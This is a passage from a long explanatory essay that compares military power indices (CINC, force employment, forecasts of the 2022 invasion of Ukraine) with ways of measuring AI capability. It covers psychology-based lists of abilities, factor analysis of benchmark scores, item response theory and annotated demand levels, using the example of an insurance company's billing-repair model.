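| Military personnel | 5% | 2% |
| Iron and steel production | 1% | 5% |
| Energy consumption | 2% | 6% |
| Total population | 10% | 1% |
| Urban population | 4% | 2% |
| **CINC (average)** | **4%** | **4%** |

Researchers usually compare two countries by their *capability ratio*, which is one country's CINC divided by the sum of both. For A and B the ratio is 0.5, an even match, although A is populous and poor and B is small, industrial and heavily armed. The index is compensatory, so A's large population makes up for its lack of steel.

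Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, tested how well the capability ratio predicts the outcomes of militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. Most of these disputes end well short of war. The records go back to 1816 and show whether one side won or the dispute ended in a stalemate. Carroll and Kenkel compared the ratio's forecasts with a baseline that ignores power and gives every dispute the same odds. The ratio's forecasts were barely more accurate than the baseline.

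Kenkel and Carroll then built a new score from the same underlying data. They gave the six components to machine-learning models as separate predictors of who would win, instead of averaging them. Some of the historical figures were missing, so they filled each gap several times with plausible values, according to their replication record for the article. They trained an ensemble, or combination of models, on the completed datasets. The resulting Dispute Outcome Expectations score estimates how likely each country in a pair would be to win a dispute with the other.

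The new score predicted outcomes about ten times as well as the capability ratio, but the ratio was a very poor predictor. If the ratio removed 1% of the baseline's error, for example, a score ten times as good would remove only 10%.

The two scores use the same components, so much of the capability ratio's failure must come from its formula. Useful information in the six figures was lost when they were averaged. CINC gives each component the same weight in every case, while a learned model can give steel more weight than population, or make the value of a large army depend on the money behind it. Carroll and Kenkel also fitted the learned score to the outcomes of disputes, an advantage CINC never had. Analysts without a record of outcomes cannot improve their formula in this way.

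The result is weak evidence about why countries win. Steel production may predict victory because countries that make steel also tend to have railways, schools and well-trained officers. A country that built steel mills to raise its score would not necessarily fight any better. The records may also contain few of the most one-sided contests, because a government that expects to lose badly may give way before a confrontation begins.

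Carroll and Kenkel also repeated a 2008 study of power and bargaining with their own measure. They found instead that conflict was always most likely when the state that benefited least from the existing arrangement had far more power. When they repeated 18 other analyses that used power as a control variable, their measure usually improved the fit, including on data they had not used for fitting.

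*The Balance of Power and War* puts less weight on the choice of measure, because the common measures of power correlate strongly and switching between them seldom changes results much. Both findings can be true, since two scores may agree on most pairs of countries, including all the obvious mismatches, and still differ on the close ones, where a forecast would be most useful. The chapter's analysis also shows how a score can look better than it is. Among pairs of countries from 1816 to 2014, the stronger country was more likely to start a confrontation, and this pattern was extremely unlikely to be due to chance, but even very large differences in power made almost no difference to the predicted probability.

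A better formula cannot make up for poor component measures. *Methods of National Power Analysis* (Kitchen, 2026) points out that military spending measures what goes into an army, so corruption and cost overruns can raise the figure without adding strength. Nigeria's reported GDP rose by 89% overnight in 2014 when its statisticians revised their method, and a formula that relies on GDP would have almost doubled the country's power score.

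Kitchen considers it a category mistake to treat national power as a single quantity, because power exists only between particular actors with particular aims. Kitchen also warns against the opposite mistake of judging power only by results. North Vietnam achieved its aims against the United States, but few people would call it the more powerful country. On this view, power is a probability of prevailing, so one defeat does not refute a high score, but a long series of defeats would. The idea can therefore be tested wherever there are enough cases.

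In *The Effective Power of Military Coalitions*, Kenkel and Ramsay argue that a coalition's power is also not the sum of its members' power, because members compete with one another and leave the effort to their partners.

### Biddle on how armies fight

*Military Power* (Biddle, 2004) argues that the largest omission from military scores is *force employment*, the way an army uses its troops and weapons. Modern firepower destroys anything that moves in the open, and since about 1917 successful armies have survived it with methods that Biddle calls the modern system. Attackers spread out, use cover, advance in small units and use covering fire to keep the enemy from shooting back. Defenders arrange their positions in depth and hold troops in reserve. An army that has mastered these methods can survive against superior weapons, even when its opponent also has more troops. Without them, an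 army may lose despite having the advantage in both.

Biddle tests the argument on battles where the balance of weapons and numbers suggests one result and force employment suggests another. In March 1918, German infantry and artillery broke through British trenches with very few tanks. Attacks with similar weapons had mostly failed for more than three years. In July 1944, three British armoured divisions attacked near Caen after a huge air bombardment, and a deep German defence stopped them. Biddle also finds that standard measures of material strength predict the winners of twentieth-century wars little better than a coin toss, which fits what Carroll and Kenkel later found for disputes.

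Biddle attributes the outcome of the 1991 Gulf War to a combination of technology and skill. He argues that American weapons were so effective because Iraqi troops made mistakes, such as digging poor fighting positions and posting too few sentries. When analysts simulated one tank battle, 73 Easting, without the Iraqi mistakes, American losses rose sharply. This suggests that skill and technology multiply each other's effects, which a weighted sum cannot represent. However, this evidence depends on the simulation's accuracy, and Davis and Blumenthal's complaint applies here too.

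Other scholars accepted much of this but questioned how widely it applied. Lawrence Freedman replied that Biddle had a theory of battle, and that winning battles isn't the same as winning a war. Michael Horowitz and Stephen Rosen doubted that methods from the age of artillery would remain decisive as weapons changed. Skill is also hard to measure in advance, because analysts can count tanks in peacetime but may see how well an army fights only when a war begins. If they infer its skill from its victories, using that skill to explain the same victories is circular.

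Skill may also depend on the resources that national indices measure. Kenkel and Ramsay estimate from data on international disputes that demographic and economic characteristics matter most for military effectiveness. A rich country with an educated population may find it easier to train soldiers in complicated methods. This might partly explain how Carroll and Kenkel's score could improve on CINC without measuring skill directly.

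### Forecasts of Russia's invasion of Ukraine

In early February 2022, according to press reports, General Mark Milley, the highest-ranking American officer, told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours of a Russian invasion. Many outside analysts also expected a quick Russian victory. Russian troops reached the outskirts of Kyiv but never took the city, and by early April they had left the Kyiv region. The reports mention no formula behind Milley's estimate, so the case tests the practice of judging armies by their size and equipment, and only indirectly tests any particular score.

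Some of the errors were in the component scores. *Not Built for Purpose* (Michael Kofman and Rob Lee, 2022) showed that many Russian battalion groups went to war seriously short of infantry, so analysts who counted each group as a full unit overestimated the force. *The Russia-Ukraine War: A Study in Analytic Failure* (Eliot Cohen and Phillips O'Brien, 2024) concluded that experts had studied Russia's modernised army closely but paid little attention to Ukraine's, which had improved a great deal since 2014. Better data could have corrected both errors without changing the method.

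Other errors concerned how Russia would use its forces. Zabrodskyi, Watling and colleagues (2022), in a RUSI study of the war's first five months, estimate that Russia outnumbered Ukraine by about 12:1 north of Kyiv, four times the ratio that the 3:1 rule requires. But the Russian plan assumed that Ukraine would hardly resist, and many soldiers learned only hours beforehand that they were going to war. Russian vehicles bunched up on a few roads, where fire from two Ukrainian artillery brigades did much to stop them. Even an accurate count of both sides' weapons would have given the wrong forecast for this battle.

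The two kinds of error are hard to separate completely. Columns without enough infantry are easier to ambush, so the shortage of soldiers made the bad plan worse, and no one can rerun the invasion with full battalions or a better plan to see which mattered more. In the Donbas that summer, Russia relied on massed artillery and slowly took ground, which is closer to what a comparison of firepower would have suggested.

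### What carries over to AI

No AI evaluation appears to have taken its formula from combat-potential scoring, and AI researchers do not seem to describe their indices as based on it. The two methods are merely similar, so the military record alone is not enough to conclude that an AI index will fail.

The dependence on the opponent applies most directly to AI, where a model's value depends on the task. If one model is three times as good as another at repairing old code but no better at repairing new code, no single ratio of their values is right for every company. To compare them, the insurance company would have to know how many of its billing faults are in old programs. Carroll and Kenkel's result gives evaluators a reason to publish all the component scores along with the average, since a buyer with records of real outcomes may be able to combine them better. Force employment also has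 a counterpart in AI, because staff can give a good model vague instructions or fail to check its work.

The greatest difference between military scoring and AI evaluation is how much evidence is available. Nobody can refight the battles behind the ATLAS casualty rates, but an evaluator can give a model the same billing fault a hundred times, then change one tool or instruction and run it another hundred times. A company that uses the model may see thousands of repairs succeed or fail in a year. AI evaluators can therefore use experiments to separate the effect of a component from the effect of how it is used, while military historians have to argue from a few cases.

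A thousand repairs by one model give a precise estimate of how that model performs, but they cover only one model. To learn whether higher-scoring models do better work, researchers need outcomes from many models, and developers may replace a model before a company has finished recording its results.

Most office tasks, such as fixing a billing fault, also lack an opponent who studies the other side and adapts, as an army does. But in fraud detection and computer security, people look for the AI system's weaknesses, and a score from last year's attacks may be no better a guide than a tank's score from a different war.

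## Choosing the components of AI capability

Engineers can't find separate parts of an AI model for planning and coding, so evaluators must decide what the components are before they can score them. Some evaluators start from theories of the human mind, while others look for patterns in the test scores of many models.

### Lists from human psychology

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose term for AI that can do roughly what people can do with their minds. To make it measurable, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes a well-educated adult as the standard and divides that adult's abilities into ten domains. The domains come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over more than a century by giving people many kinds of test and studying which scores correlate. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such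 as reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

Kevin McGrew, a psychologist and co-author, had earlier listed 16 broad abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains that the AI list leaves out six physical or sensory abilities, such as smell and touch. Each of the ten domains is worth 10 points.

| Domain | Example of a test | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
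|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities around a fixed appointment | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Apply a series of changes to a short list of numbers | 2 | 4 |
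| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address the user gave earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Pick the flat pattern that cannot fold into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Decide whether two made-up words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much of a text as possible in 60 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

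Both models are old by now, but their profiles show how much the choice of components affects what evaluators can see. McGrew's list treats storing and retrieving long-term memories as one ability. If Hendrycks and colleagues had also combined them, by averaging the two scores, GPT-5 would have scored 2 for memory, and the profile would not have shown that it stored nothing.

The tests are narrow on purpose, because on a broad task strength in one ability might hide a model's weakness in another. Anyone can check a model on each ability by hand, using the best tests available at the time rather than a fixed set of questions. The list of abilities can therefore outlast any one benchmark, but two evaluators who choose different tests may give the same model different scores.

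The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, made a list for policymakers. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* gives a practical reason for measuring abilities instead of tasks: a modern economy has thousands of distinct work tasks but only a small number of basic abilities. The list has nine:

- language
- social interaction
- problem solving
- creativity
- metacognition (awareness of one's own thinking) and critical thinking
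- knowledge, learning and memory
- vision
- manipulation of objects
- robotic intelligence

A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and testing experts helped develop a five-level scale for each ability. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and level 5 is full human ability. The experts rate AI using existing tests and competitions, and use their own judgement for whatever those don't cover. In November 2024 they rated AI at level 2 or 3 on each of the nine abilities.

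Each of these ratings describes the best AI of any kind, and no single system on the market had all nine. The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* rated creativity at level 3 because of programs such as AlphaZero, which plays board games, while language models were typically at level 2. The rating for manipulation came from robotic arms. The OECD has since compared the nine abilities with the requirements of different occupations, and such a comparison could make AI look closer to doing a whole job than any one system is.

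The levels are not fully comparable across scales either. Some scales measure AI against an average person and others against an expert, so level 3 in language and level 3 in vision may not be equally impressive.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) presents Google DeepMind's list, which draws on psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science. The list has eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions, which include planning and self-restraint. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, depend on using several basic faculties together.

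Burnell and colleagues propose testing each faculty with a variety of tasks, kept private so that models cannot have seen the answers in training. A representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would do the same tasks under the same conditions. A model's score for a faculty would be the percentage of these adults it beats. This would put all ten scores on one scale, although beating 80% of people at memory may be worth much more to an employer than beating 80% of them at social cognition.

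So far this is mostly a plan, and the profiles that Burnell and colleagues show are of imaginary systems. Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced the list in *Measuring progress toward AGI* and offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing. These included executive functions, which the insurance company would need to know about.

The three lists treat planning differently. Hendrycks and colleagues give it 1 point out of 100, as a small part of on-the-spot reasoning. Burnell and colleagues put it among the executive functions, and the OECD has no separate scale for it. Hendrycks and colleagues make speed a full domain, but Burnell and colleagues leave it off their list of faculties because it depends partly on hardware and networks. All three teams started from research on the human mind, so evaluators who draw on that research evidently still have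 a good deal of choice about which components to measure.

### Components from test scores

The other approach can start without a theory of the mind. Suppose evaluators give four tests to many models and calculate how closely the scores on each pair of tests correlate. A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together, and a correlation of 0 means that they have no such relationship. The numbers in this example are invented.

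| | History | Law | Coding | Debugging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **History** | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Law** | 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Coding** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 |
| **Debugging** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |

All the correlations are positive, but history correlates most strongly with law, and coding with debugging. *Factor analysis* is a method for finding a few hidden dimensions, or factors, that could have produced such a table. *Principal component analysis*, a closely related method, computes the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation among models as possible, then a second sum that captures as much as possible of what remains, and so on. Although these sums are called principal components, they are not abilities that someone tests separately.

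Analysts first rescale the scores on the four tests so that each test has a variance of 1, for a total of 4. In this example, the first principal component gives all four tests the same weight. Its variance is the sum of any row of the table, 1 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.8, so it explains 2.8/4, or 70%, of the variation. The second component gives the knowledge tests positive weights and the programming tests negative weights of the same size. Its variance is 1 + 0.8 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.8, or another 20%. Each component's weights form an eigenvector of the table, as the weapon scores do in the potential-antipotential method.

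The first studies of language models found different numbers of factors in their test scores. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), by Burnell and others, analysed 29 models and found three factors, which seemed to represent comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting text). In 2024, Ilić and Gignac published an analysis of 591 models, in which a single general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation. They had tried to sort the tests into several broad abilities, but no such arrangement fitted the scores acceptably, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). The arrangement that did fit had the general factor and one narrower factor, which combined reading and writing with specialist knowledge.

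*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (Burnham, Epoch AI, 2025) analyzed newer benchmarks and also found one large principal component, but it explained only about half of the variation in scores. The second component was barely larger than one calculated from random numbers. It separated models that were relatively better at practical computer work from models that were relatively better at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on it and several OpenAI models lowest, hence the title.

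Analyses from 2026 again find a dominant factor. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found that this factor explains almost 70% of the variation in scores, and that up to three factors are larger than chance would produce. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) calculated that it explains 90% for 19 models on five well-known benchmarks.

Krakauer also split the models by release date, using four of the benchmarks. The first component explained 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards, when developers had begun to train models specifically for reasoning. The drop might mean models are becoming more specialised, but Krakauer treats the result as provisional. The scores of four models can vary in at most three independent ways, so the first component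 would explain a large share of the variation even by chance.

### From one factor to one number

Even if one factor explains most of the differences among models, the insurance company may still need separate scores. Psychologists have debated whether one factor explains human test scores since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Spearman proposed that a single general intelligence was the cause. Critics replied that the same pattern would appear if each test drew on many small skills, because any two tests would share some of them. The first principal component of human test scores usually explains 40–60% of the variation, but psychologists still test the broad abilities separately.

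Burnham describes a similar choice for AI. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs all tasks, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them, so developers work on all of them and the scores still rise together. Benchmark results look much the same in both worlds, but the difference would matter to a company whose billing system uses an obscure programming language. A high general score would be good evidence that a model can handle that language in the deep world, but weak evidence in the contingent world unless the developer had trained the model on something similar.

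The correlations may also be higher than they would be among only the models a buyer is considering. Among children aged four to sixteen, shoe size correlates with arithmetic skill because both increase with age, but the correlation mostly disappears among ten-year-olds. Release dates affect model comparisons in the same way. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* cautions that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlation between benchmarks that cover a long period. Krakauer adds that language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and that developers work to improve their results on known benchmarks. Scores could correlate for all these reasons even without a single underlying ability.

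Two benchmarks can be highly correlated and still rank many pairs of models differently. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. If scores follow a normal distribution, a rank correlation of 0.73 means that the two benchmarks rank nearly a quarter of all pairs of models in opposite order.

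In the invented table, the first component explains 70% of the variation, yet for about a third of models, the average knowledge score and the average programming score would differ by more than 0.9 standard deviations. That is roughly the gap between a median model and one that just reaches the top fifth.

Real models show such gaps. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method behind Epoch's index, which gives each model one number. They use one number for simplicity and acknowledge that it cannot cleanly capture capability. When they used it to predict scores on individual benchmarks, several Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on GeoBench, which tests the use of images along with text. Some Gemini models did the opposite. Training can also push abilities in opposite directions. In the study of 29 models,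 those trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at language modelling.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found a general factor among 156 models, then gave ten advanced models some tests that neuropsychologists use on patients. In one, the player opens boxes to look for hidden tokens and should avoid boxes that cannot contain one. The 11 human participants found this fairly easy. GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 when it saw only a picture of the boxes, and 0.99 when the picture came with a text description that added no new information. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 on an easy picture version, and its results varied widely across three identical runs. A buyer could not have predicted these weaknesses from a high general score.

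A single scale works even less well when it has to include people. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract visual puzzles and little better than chance on very hard science questions, while many models do the reverse. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, therefore fits four dimensions: fluid intelligence (solving unfamiliar puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (carrying out long tasks), and "legacy QA" (mainly older question-answering tests). The four dimensions were much better than a single dimension at predicting scores that the researchers had held back.

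These four dimensions, however, depend on the researchers' assumptions as well as the data. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and repeated runs of the calculation produced different dimensions until the researchers added assumptions, for example that a new release in a model family is usually better than the one before. The fourth dimension seems to group tests partly by age, since the benchmarks that define it most clearly had no results from models released after mid-2024.

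Starting from data also has a more general problem. The factors depend heavily on which models and benchmarks analysts include, as *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) points out. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the conflict between the early studies to this kind of problem. Factor analysis can find the structure of a mind only if the tests cover nearly all the relevant abilities. Psychologists took decades to assemble such a set of tests for people, and AI may need a different one.

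The evidence so far supports using a single overall score to make a shortlist for a broad mix of familiar work, but it doesn't support skipping the separate scores for a particular job, especially one that differs from the benchmarks.

### Human categories and AI systems

Lists of components from psychology avoid the problem of sparse data, but human categories may not fit machines. Zhou and colleagues accept that "reasoning" and "comprehension" are meaningful for AI but consider "working memory" and "processing speed" not very informative.

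The box test shows why memory is difficult to compare between people and models. In the original version, people have to remember which boxes they have opened. The models Haznitrama and colleagues tested retain nothing from one turn to the next, so the researchers gave them a full record of earlier moves each time. This removed the hardest part for people, who lost points because they forgot and scored nearly perfectly when they had the record too. Models often failed to use the record. Low memory scores therefore had different causes in people and models, and a remedy for one cause, such as taking notes, would not necessarily help with the other.

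One reply is that a component doesn't have to correspond to anything inside the model as long as it predicts performance. Burnell and colleagues similarly define their faculties by what a system can accomplish and leave open how it does so. They also expect their list of faculties to change, since AI systems already have abilities that people lack, such as perceiving their surroundings with laser scanners.

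Zhou and colleagues include some components that aren't mental abilities. One is *volume*, the amount of work in a single question, which helps explain failures. If a model gets 95% of simple sums right and its errors are independent, it will get ten sums in a row right only about 60% of the time, although no sum needs more skill than the others. Zhou and colleagues rated how much of each component a question requires and used the ratings to predict whether a model would answer correctly. Their predictions were more accurate than those of methods that learned directly from the wording of the questions, particularly for new kinds of task.

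This reply holds for components that have passed such a test, but most of those on the psychological lists haven't yet been tested against real work. Hendrycks and colleagues state that their score does not directly predict automation, and Burnell and colleagues write that researchers still need to show how each faculty relates to practical performance.

A component that predicts performance well without causing it may also stop predicting it when something else changes. For example, steel output might predict which countries win wars, but building steel mills might not help a country win them. Similarly, a model's working-memory scores might predict how well it repairs the billing code only until the company gives it a notebook for keeping track of the code.

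### Abilities that all adults share

A list of components can be incomplete even if every component on it predicts performance. Job advertisements for billing clerks, for example, don't ask for the ability to remember a manager's instructions the next day. Employers look for qualities that distinguish one applicant from another and take the rest for granted. Prunty and colleagues argue that this is reasonable when all the applicants are adult humans, but an AI system may lack an ability that nobody thought to check.

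Tests for people have the same gap. An earlier OECD report noted that many lists of skills leave out basic abilities, such as navigating a complicated space or understanding simple rules about how the world works. Testers rarely measure these abilities in healthy adults, who differ little in them.

Factor analysis cannot identify an ability that everyone has, because it relies on correlations between test scores, and scores that do not vary cannot correlate with anything. Theories that psychologists built from correlations among adults' test scores are therefore likely to miss whatever all adults can do. Factor analysis of AI models' scores would also miss an ability that every model lacks. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for long-term memory storage, so an analysis of models like these could not have revealed that the ability was missing. Hendrycks and colleagues noticed because they took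 their list of abilities from elsewhere, and it included memory storage.

Evaluators can find candidates for the missing components in research on animals, young children and patients with brain injuries, whose basic abilities do vary. For example, Prunty and colleagues scored models on object permanence, which researchers often study in infants.

Evaluators may also leave out a component because they cannot measure it. Prunty and colleagues began with 18 abilities and had two AI models rate how much of each ability every test question required. The two sets of ratings did not agree for attention or for *prospective memory* (remembering to do something later), so the researchers dropped both abilities. They merged the other 16 into eight groups because questions that required a lot of one ability often required a lot of others too. These decisions were sensible given the available questions,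 but the insurance company still needs a model that remembers to release the repair on the right night.

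## Measuring one component, and why its score can be wrong

To measure a component, evaluators usually give a model a set of questions about it and report the percentage it answers correctly. The insurance company's score of 75% for planning is an example. The score doesn't show how hard a job the model could plan, just as a high jumper's success rate doesn't show how high they can jump.

### From percent correct to ability

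*Item response theory*, which psychologists developed for human tests, separates ability from difficulty. It places the test taker's ability and the difficulty of each test item on the same scale, then calculates the chance of a correct answer from the distance between them. A common version is the logistic model:

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *d*)))

Here *P* is the probability of success, *θ* (theta) is the ability, and *d* is the item's *demand level*, or how much of the component the item requires. The slope *a* sets how sharply *P* falls as demand rises. When ability equals demand, *P* is 50%.

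Suppose the billing model has a planning ability of 3.2 and a slope of 1.5. For an item at level 2, *a*(*θ* − *d*) is 1.5 × 1.2 = 1.8, so the probability of success is 1 / (1 + exp(−1.8)), or 86%. The table shows what happens on two tests of 100 items each.

| Demand level | Chance of success | Items on the easy test | Items on the hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86% | 80 | 0 |
| 3 | 57% | 20 | 20 |
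| 4 | 23% | 0 | 80 |
| **Expected score** | | **80%** | **30%** |

The model scores 80% on the easy test and 30% on the hard one, with no change in ability. A rival with an ability of 4.0 would score about 56% on the hard test. If the model's developer published only the easy-test score and the rival's developer published only the hard-test score, a buyer who compared 80% with 56% would choose the weaker planner.

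The slope matters to the buyer too. A high jumper has a very steep curve, clearing almost every bar below their limit and almost none above it. If the billing model's slope were 0.5 instead of 1.5, it would succeed on 65% of items at level 2 and 40% at level 4. Its ability would still be 3.2, but the company would find it much harder to predict which jobs were safe to hand over.

To use the formula, evaluators need a demand level for every item. In ordinary item response theory, they estimate it from the answers of many test takers, so an item that few solve gets a high value. This works for people, who change little from one year to the next. With AI models, as Zhou and colleagues point out, the estimates shift whenever analysts add new models, just as factors do. A new item also has no estimate until many models have tried it, so the company couldn't use this method to forecast success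 on a new billing fault.

### Rating the items instead of the models

Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem by rating the items directly, using a method they call ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels". The paper appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in *Nature* in April 2026.

The method starts with 18 rubrics, or written scoring guides. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover other things that make an item harder, its volume and its *atypicality* (how unlikely it is to have appeared elsewhere). Each rubric describes levels from 0 to 5 and above, with three example items per level. As a rule of thumb, about one person in ten can solve an item at level 2, one in 100 at level 3 and one in 1,000 at level 4. A separate rating records how hard the answer is to guess, since guessing is easier in a multiple-choice test.

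OpenAI's language model GPT-4o then applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks, producing almost 290,000 ratings. To check them, five of the paper's authors rated a sample of 900 items and settled their larger disagreements with the Delphi technique. GPT-4o's agreement with the group averaged 0.86 on an index where anything above 0.7 counts as good. GPT-4o therefore seems to apply the rubrics much as their authors would, but this doesn't establish that the rubrics measure difficulty correctly.

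Prunty and colleagues, who use the same kind of ratings, think there is only a limited risk of circularity when one language model rates the items that test others, because the rater only applies criteria that human experts wrote. A rater could still misjudge difficulty in a way that other language models share, so it is better to test whether the ratings predict which items models get right and wrong.

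Evaluators can use the ratings to draw a curve for each ability. For knowledge of natural science, they keep only the items on which no other demand exceeds the science demand, since a model might otherwise fail a science question because the logic is difficult. They calculate the model's success rate at each level of science demand, fit a logistic curve, and take the level at which the model succeeds half the time as its ability. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B answered 62% of these science items correctly and had an ability of 4.3.

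The estimates are less certain at the top of the scale. The test set contains few items at level 5 or above, so any ability estimate above 5 is an extrapolation. It also depends on an invented data point, zero success at level 20, which the researchers give half the total weight in the fit. The 15 models they tested date from early 2025 or before. Current models are considerably stronger, so testing them would require harder items.

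Demand levels can explain results that look contradictory. A small reasoning model from DeepSeek scored 90.5% on GSM8K, a benchmark of primary-school arithmetic problems, but 13.3% on the hard version of OlymMATH, which uses olympiad problems. Both are supposed to test mathematical reasoning. The model's ability was 4.5 for quantitative reasoning and 4.3 for logical reasoning. A typical GSM8K item demands level 2 of the first and level 1 of the second, while the OlymMATH items demand about 4 and sometimes 5. The model also scored slightly lower on GPQA, a set of science questions, than on the easy version of OlymMATH because GPQA requires a lot of scientific knowledge, even though it requires less reasoning.

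### How well demand levels predict success

To test whether the ratings could predict success on individual items, Zhou and colleagues trained a *random forest*, which combines the votes of many decision trees, for each of the 15 models. It used an item's 18 demand levels and guessability rating to estimate the chance that the model would answer correctly. They compared it with two baselines that worked from the question's wording. One was a random forest that used a numerical summary of the words, and the other was a small Llama model trained to read the question and predict the result.

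They measured *discrimination* with AUROC, the probability that the predictor gave a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen item that the model got right than to one that it got wrong. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. They also measured *calibration error*, the average gap between predicted and actual success rates. If a model solves 66% of the items for which the predictor gave it a 70% chance, the gap is 0.04. The figures in the table come from Zhou and colleagues' preprint and are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

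| Items to predict | Demand levels | Word summary | Trained Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AUROC (higher is better)** | | | |
| Familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| **Calibration error (lower is better)** | | | |
| Familiar tasks | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| New tasks | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| New benchmarks | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

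On familiar tasks, the trained Llama separated right answers from wrong ones as well as the demand levels did, but its calibration was worse. The advantage of demand levels grew when the researchers held back whole tasks or benchmarks from training. For pairs of items from a new benchmark, one answered correctly and one incorrectly, predictions based on demand levels gave the correctly answered item the higher chance of success about three times in four. A plain average score can't separate the two, because it gives every item the same chance of success.

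Predictions for the strongest model, OpenAI's o1, deteriorated more than the average. For GPT-4o, the AUROC fell from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on new benchmarks, while for o1, an early reasoning model, it fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline partly to a lack of items hard enough to challenge such models. If they are right, adding harder items should restore the accuracy. Until someone tries this, the o1 result is probably a better guide than the GPT-4o result to current models, nearly all of which reason before they answer.

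The items were also tidier than most real work. The insurance company has to deal with a customer's complaint even if it is ambiguous, but the researchers removed more than a quarter of their original 21,996 items, mainly because the official answer looked doubtful or two AI graders did not clearly agree on whether GPT-4o had answered correctly.

In the preprint, six of the 18 components predicted success about as well as the full set, so good prediction doesn't prove that all 18 are necessary. The other twelve may still help explain a failure or matter more for future models, but these results alone would not justify measuring them separately.

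### Comparing levels across components

Zhou and colleagues intended the scales to be comparable, so that level 4 in logic would be as rare among people as level 4 in history. They had not checked this against human results, and one of their examples casts doubt on it. In a well-known puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is out, and the test taker has to say where Sally will look for it. They suggest this puzzle may be level 4 for social understanding. By their rule of thumb, only one person in 1,000 could solve a level 4 task, but most children can solve this one by about age five.

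In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) try to recalibrate the scales using data from human tests, including the PISA and TIMSS school assessments. The pupils who take these tests are not representative of the world population, so the researchers give a language model a description of the group, the test item and the group's success rate, and ask it to estimate the success rate for the world population. They then convert this estimate into a level. On the recalibrated scales, AI models scored higher relative to people in knowledge than in the other abilities.

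To check the method, Romero and colleagues had the language model predict the results of a full test sample from those of a subgroup, and the best version made small errors. But everyone in the sample had taken the tests, so the check provides little evidence about adults who left school decades ago or never attended, who make up much of the population the new scale is supposed to represent. For now, the company can use a model's planning curve to judge which planning jobs are too hard for the model, but it should be wary of concluding that a model that scores level 4 in planning and level 3 in memory is better at planning than at remembering.

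To use the method, the company would have to rate its own billing faults. Prunty and colleagues found this impractical for most jobs, because employees don't have time to rate every task and few employers have a suitable collection of past tasks for an AI to rate. A software team with an archive of complaints and repairs may be an exception.

### Tests that measure something else

If a model's answers are misleading, the ability estimated by fitting a curve to them will be misleading too. For example, answers that are easy to guess or were in the training data inflate the score, while an awkward answer format or a lack of tools the model needs lowers it.

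In psychology, *construct validity* is the degree to which a test score is evidence about what the test is supposed to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed the construct validity of 445 language-model benchmarks. They searched 46,114 papers from leading AI conferences, filtered them by keyword and with a language model, and had 29 experts read the remaining papers.

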